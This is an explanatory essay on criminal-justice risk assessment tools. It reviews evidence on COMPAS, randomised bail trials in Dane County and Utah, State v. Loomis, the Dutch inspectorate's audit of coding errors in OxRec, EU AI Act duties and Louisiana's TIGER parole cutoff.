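A biased tool could still be an improvement if the people it advises do worse. Dressel and Farid tested this in 2018 by paying people online $1 each to read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and anyone who got more than 65% right received another $5. Dressel and Farid concluded that people with no training were about as accurate and as fair as COMPAS, which is right about 65% of the time.

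Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that COMPAS did slightly better than the participants, and that only groups of 20 matched it. They also thought the test was too easy, because its descriptions left out everything irrelevant, whereas a judge has to pick the useful facts out of a thick file and rarely learns how their predictions turned out.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in 2020. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who received no immediate feedback were considerably less accurate, and the good results in the earlier study probably came from its design. This weakens the claim that anyone can match COMPAS, but it doesn't show how COMPAS compares with a judge, because none of the participants had met a defendant or had to answer for a mistake.

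The New York study compared an algorithm with working judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk, rather than just detaining the next-riskiest people. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut either crime by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant missed court dates.

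That is better evidence than the online experiments, though it isn't direct evidence about COMPAS. The researchers built their own algorithm, which was more complex than most tools in use, and they calculated the gains by assuming that judges would have followed its recommendations.

### What judges do with a score

Many studies of real use compare decisions before and after a court adopts a tool. Crime rates, laws and judges can also change around the same time, so a difference in decisions may not be due to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence that tools had affected racial groups differently, but also found that few of the studies were of good quality.

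A randomised trial avoids this problem. The first in the field took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in dozens of US jurisdictions. The tool uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation on release. Judges saw this material before deciding on bail in randomly chosen cases, and decided without it in the rest.

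Random selection also deals with part of the missing-outcomes problem. The two sets of cases should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. Suppose each set has 1,000 cases, and judges release 720 people when they have the score and 700 when they don't. If 150 of the 720 and 140 of the 700 reoffend, the score has led to 10 more releases of people who reoffend and 10 more of people who do not. A researcher can calculate these differences without knowing what any detained person would have done.

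The trial covered 1,891 cases. Drawing on analyses of the trial, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judge's decision agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time. Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to false positives (here, cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended) or false negatives, either overall or when the researchers looked at racial groups separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who published the latest of these analyses in 2025, also found that following the recommendations automatically would have produced more false positives than the judge did alone.

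These results are good evidence against a large effect in Dane County, but weaker evidence against a modest effect on one racial group, since each group contains only some of the cases. The trial varied whether the judge saw the recommendation, so it could not show what happens when officials have to follow one. A judge who sees the tool's recommendation in half of all cases may also start to use similar criteria in the other half, which would make the trial understate the tool's influence.

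A related trial in Utah shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties. Their figures imply that judges agreed with the recommendation in 48% of cases when they saw it and in 42% when they did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The difference came almost entirely from cases where the tool advised release without cash bail. Judges chose such release in 28% of these cases when they saw the advice and in 20% when they did not. The Utah judges were generally harsher than the tool, whereas in Dane County the tool was harsher than the judges. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but local rules and judges differ, so results from one county may not hold in another.

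Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores in general because a score estimates what a person will do if released without conditions, but not whether cash bail would change that behaviour. Some people would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, and bail would make others more likely to reoffend. Scores could be equally accurate for two groups even if detention prevents less reoffending in one of them. The same policy would then impose more useless detention on that group.

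Evidence from sentencing suggests that judges can introduce racial disparities when they depart from a risk score's advice, even if the score itself is unbiased. Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its advice and that its influence faded over time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, these departures varied with a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones.

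Nobody assigned the Virginia cases at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial would give. Black and white defendants with the same score may have differed in ways that a judge could see but the data did not record. But the study covers real sentences over several years, so it shows how judges' habits change better than a short randomized trial would. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had strictly followed the score, there would have been fewer prison sentences and slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people among those with the same score, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

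## Who can require a test, and what audits have found

Independent researchers could test COMPAS because they could get the scores under Florida's open-records law. Defendants have more reason than researchers to want a test, but they usually cannot require one.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS scores in his presentence report all rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, the score described groups rather than him, and COMPAS took his sex into account.

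In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The justices reasoned that he could check the answers in the report, which came from public records or from him, and could dispute what the score meant. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The justices also reasoned that including sex makes the score more accurate because men and women reoffend at different rates.

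The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Presentence reports must include warnings that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

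Loomis could have corrected a wrong date of first arrest, but he could not check the score itself, because he could not find out how much that date counted or whether the software added everything up properly. The justices did not know either, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Loomis's complaint concerned sex rather than race, so the court never had to compare errors between racial groups. Judges who read the warning about race must still guess how large the problem is and what to do about it.

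### The Dutch audit of OxRec

Publishing the formula would have helped Loomis, but the Dutch experience with OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) suggests that publication isn't enough. Its developers at the University of Oxford published the formula and weights. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018 for their advice to prosecutors and courts. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and for seven years nobody corrected a basic mistake in their software.

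*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), a January 2026 audit by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), revealed the mistake. The inspectors had access that no defendant has. They read the source code and its version history, studied the validation research and training material, interviewed managers and five probation workers, and obtained figures on how often workers agreed with the tool. They also checked compliance with privacy, discrimination and AI law.

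The Dutch version of OxRec turns 13 facts about a person, including age, sex, income and drug misuse, into the chance of reoffending within one and two years. A chance of general reoffending below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. In the code, the inspectorate found three faults:

- Programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had been detained and people who had not, so detained people scored too low and the others too high.
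- The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people ended up with the right formula by accident.
- The weight for drug problems in the general score was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the risk of people with such problems look too low.

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate listed every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended (with their adjustment for the Netherlands) and once as the probation software did, and compared the resulting categories.

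| Category given by the probation software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The inspectorate's summary and the government both describe the first column as an error in about 21% of cases, but the figure is a share of possible combinations, not of cases. Each combination counts once, whether it fits thousands of defendants or none. Half of them, for instance, describe someone with a severe mental illness, which must be a far higher share than in any real caseload. The probation software had no field for such illnesses and assumed that nobody had one, so it gave people with one scores that were too low.

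The way the tool records detention pushes the result in the same direction. Three of its four options are six months or longer, and the swap lowered the score for all three. The real caseload also included suspects and convicted people who had never been detained, and the swap raised their scores. If these people were the majority, scores that were too high may have been more common than scores that were too low.

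Part of the 21% comes from a deliberate choice. The original OxRec also included migration background, which the probation organisations had left out to avoid direct discrimination. The simulation used the original as its standard, so it counted some of the effect of this omission as error.

### Old data from another country

Even without coding errors, OxRec would have been a doubtful fit. Its weights came from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held at some point between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch probation workers also applied it to people who had not been convicted. Rahwan and colleagues had raised this problem of unfamiliar data with parole algorithms.

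Before adopting the tool, the probation organisations had the developers test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their reoffending. The developers reduced everyone's predictions by the same factor, which corrects the average but cannot improve the ranking of one person against another. Nor can it correct a tool that overestimates one ethnic group more than another. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The tool's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

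Some of the loss may come from changed definitions, which affected 11 of the 13 inputs. For example, the Swedish data counted people as having work if they were paid for at least four hours a month, but Dutch probation workers also counted volunteering and caring for children.

The probation organisations removed migration background by giving everyone 30.75% of its weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The inspectorate objected that the weights depend on one another, so removing an input properly requires retraining the tool. Retraining should make the tool more accurate but could also strengthen indirect discrimination. If migration background predicts recorded reoffending, retraining without it may shift some of its weight to correlated inputs, such as a person's neighbourhood.

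### Neighbourhood and income

The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, since some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The responsible minister replied that the score selected people by socioeconomic status, not ethnicity. This doesn't answer the objection, because a score that selects people by socioeconomic status can also select them by ethnicity.

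The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use them only if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists, the benefits outweigh the harm and the agency keeps monitoring quality. The inspectorate found that the probation organisations had not met these conditions, and concluded that the ban on discrimination prohibited the way they were using OxRec.

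The organisations had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the predicted chance by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, it probably does little harm to most people, but it also can't improve the predictions much, which weakens the case for keeping it. Nobody had measured the effect of removing income.

The inspectorate's finding on discrimination concerns OxRec's inputs and the missing safeguards. The inspectorate did not compare false positive rates or calibration for people with and without a migration background, so its audit does not show whether OxRec's errors affected one group more than the other.

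### What probation workers did with the score

Probation workers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, and their training material described it as support for their own judgement. But they heard in a training podcast that their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin. The software showed them the score immediately before they gave their conclusion, but not which answers had raised it.

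Their conclusions matched OxRec's category 78% of the time. As the Utah trial showed, agreement is a poor measure of influence, and the inspectorate accepted that nobody could tell what the workers would have concluded without the score. Some of the five workers it interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and sometimes settled doubtful cases, though others stressed that they could depart from it. The inspectorate also found references to OxRec in 97 published court judgments, but did not study whether the scores had changed any sentence.

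### The pause and the government's reply

The probation organisations paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the audit became public. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary told parliament that programmers had corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn. Until the tool returned, probation workers would rely on structured judgement and have colleagues check their advice.

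The inspectorate had reported its first findings in mid-2025. In the written exchange *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Struijs, a member of parliament, asked why the pause had taken so long. Van Bruggen, by then the state secretary, answered that the organisations had needed time to agree new working methods. They therefore kept using the tool for more than six months after they had reason to think it was faulty.

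The government also said it could not establish whether the faults had changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct a probation worker's judgement. That is a good reason not to name individual victims. But if the organisations have kept the original answers, they could run the corrected formula on them and count how many real people had been in the wrong category. With data on migration background, they could also compare groups.

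In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), another exchange published the same day, Van Bruggen said there was no known case in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly harsher punishment. This is weak reassurance because the government has also said that the effects cannot be traced. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note, officials wrote that the advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

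The government wants to resume using OxRec once the organisations have made all the improvements. They have to remove neighbourhood and income from the tool only if a review finds that the distinction these factors create is unjustified. In March 2026, Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in the autumn. It is unclear whether the tool has since come back into use.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

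The European Union's AI Act will make some testing compulsory. Since February 2025 it has also banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The inspectorate concluded that the ban does not cover OxRec, because a probation worker makes the final assessment and uses other information too. This exemption therefore depends on human judgement, which the inspectorate thought was at risk, and it would be much harder to defend if workers simply copied the score.

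Tools that assess the risk of reoffending but fall outside the ban count as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, examine the training data for bias, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. The Act does not specify which measure of fairness a tool must satisfy or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

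These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of tool. The inspectorate gives a later date for OxRec, 2 August 2030, because the Act gives public authorities extra time for systems already in use. A significant redesign can end that extra time early, so retraining OxRec could make the duties apply sooner.

The Act's rules apply only to an "AI system", which must infer from its inputs how to produce an output. The probation organisations argued that OxRec was not one because it does not keep learning, but the inspectorate replied that the definition does not require this. OxRec qualifies because its developers used Cox regression, a statistical method, to learn the weights from data on who had reoffended.

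The inspectorate reached the opposite conclusion about STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, three tools that Dutch probation workers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It does not consider them AI because people devised their scoring rules, which award whole points for each answer. But the developers of STATIC-99R also chose its questions by checking which facts were associated with reoffending, and having a person round the weights does not help a defendant who receives a high score. Workers agreed with these tools 82% of the time, slightly more often than with OxRec. Two of the three had never been validated on Dutch offenders.

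Some rules apply even to simple tools. European data protection law required a privacy impact assessment for all four tools, but the probation organisations had done none.

### Louisiana's cutoff for parole

Dutch probation workers could overrule a score, but a Louisiana law passed in 2024 lets prisoners seek parole only if a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) rates them low risk. Prisoners with a moderate or high score cannot put their case to the parole board at all, so such a score is close to a denial of parole.

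ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high risk scores. One was a nearly blind 70-year-old wheelchair user whose parole hearing was cancelled two months before it was due. The number affected is lower than 13,000, because some of these prisoners could not have sought parole anyway.

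Governor Jeff Landry, who signed the law, presented the state's new crime laws as protecting the public and victims. A fixed cutoff also has the advantage of consistency, because it allows no departures from the score. In Virginia, such departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

Critics object that TIGER relies on facts such as criminal record, work history and age at first arrest, so a prisoner can do little to improve the score. Courses completed and years of good behaviour do not count. They also argue that the law will harm Black prisoners more, because unequal policing affects criminal records. This is plausible, but showing it would require scores, broken down by race, for prisoners who meet every other condition for parole. The consistency argument has the same weakness, since a rule can be applied consistently and still rely on a biased score.

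Louisiana also abolished parole for almost everyone whose crime took place on or after 1 August 2024. TIGER does not affect them, so a fall in the total number of parole releases would not measure its effect. For prisoners with earlier crimes, a further legal question is whether the cutoff retroactively increases their punishment. The US Supreme Court's test for changes to parole rules is whether they create a significant risk of longer imprisonment.

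The cutoff also makes TIGER harder to check because it leaves more outcomes unobserved. The state can follow people with moderate or high scores only after they have served their full terms, when they are older and live under different conditions.

### US rules on testing and human decisions

Virginia took a different approach in 2025, with a law that requires a human to make decisions on matters such as bail, sentencing and parole, even when an AI tool has supplied a recommendation or prediction. Defendants can challenge the use of the tool by any existing legal means. Such a law would not have exposed the faults in OxRec, because a human also made every one of those Dutch assessments.

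Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial tools more directly addresses the problem Loomis faced by requiring developers to open the data and records behind a tool to public inspection and testing. Developers cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret, and defendants can see the calculations behind their own scores. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools regularly, which puts the burden of testing on the agency instead of the defendant.

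The First Step Act of 2018 requires the attorney general to review the federal prison system's risk assessment tool every year and publish the results. The review must compare reoffending rates across demographic groups for prisoners with the same risk classification, and the attorney general must correct any unwarranted disparities. The comparison is essentially a test of calibration, so it does not cover gaps in false positive rates.
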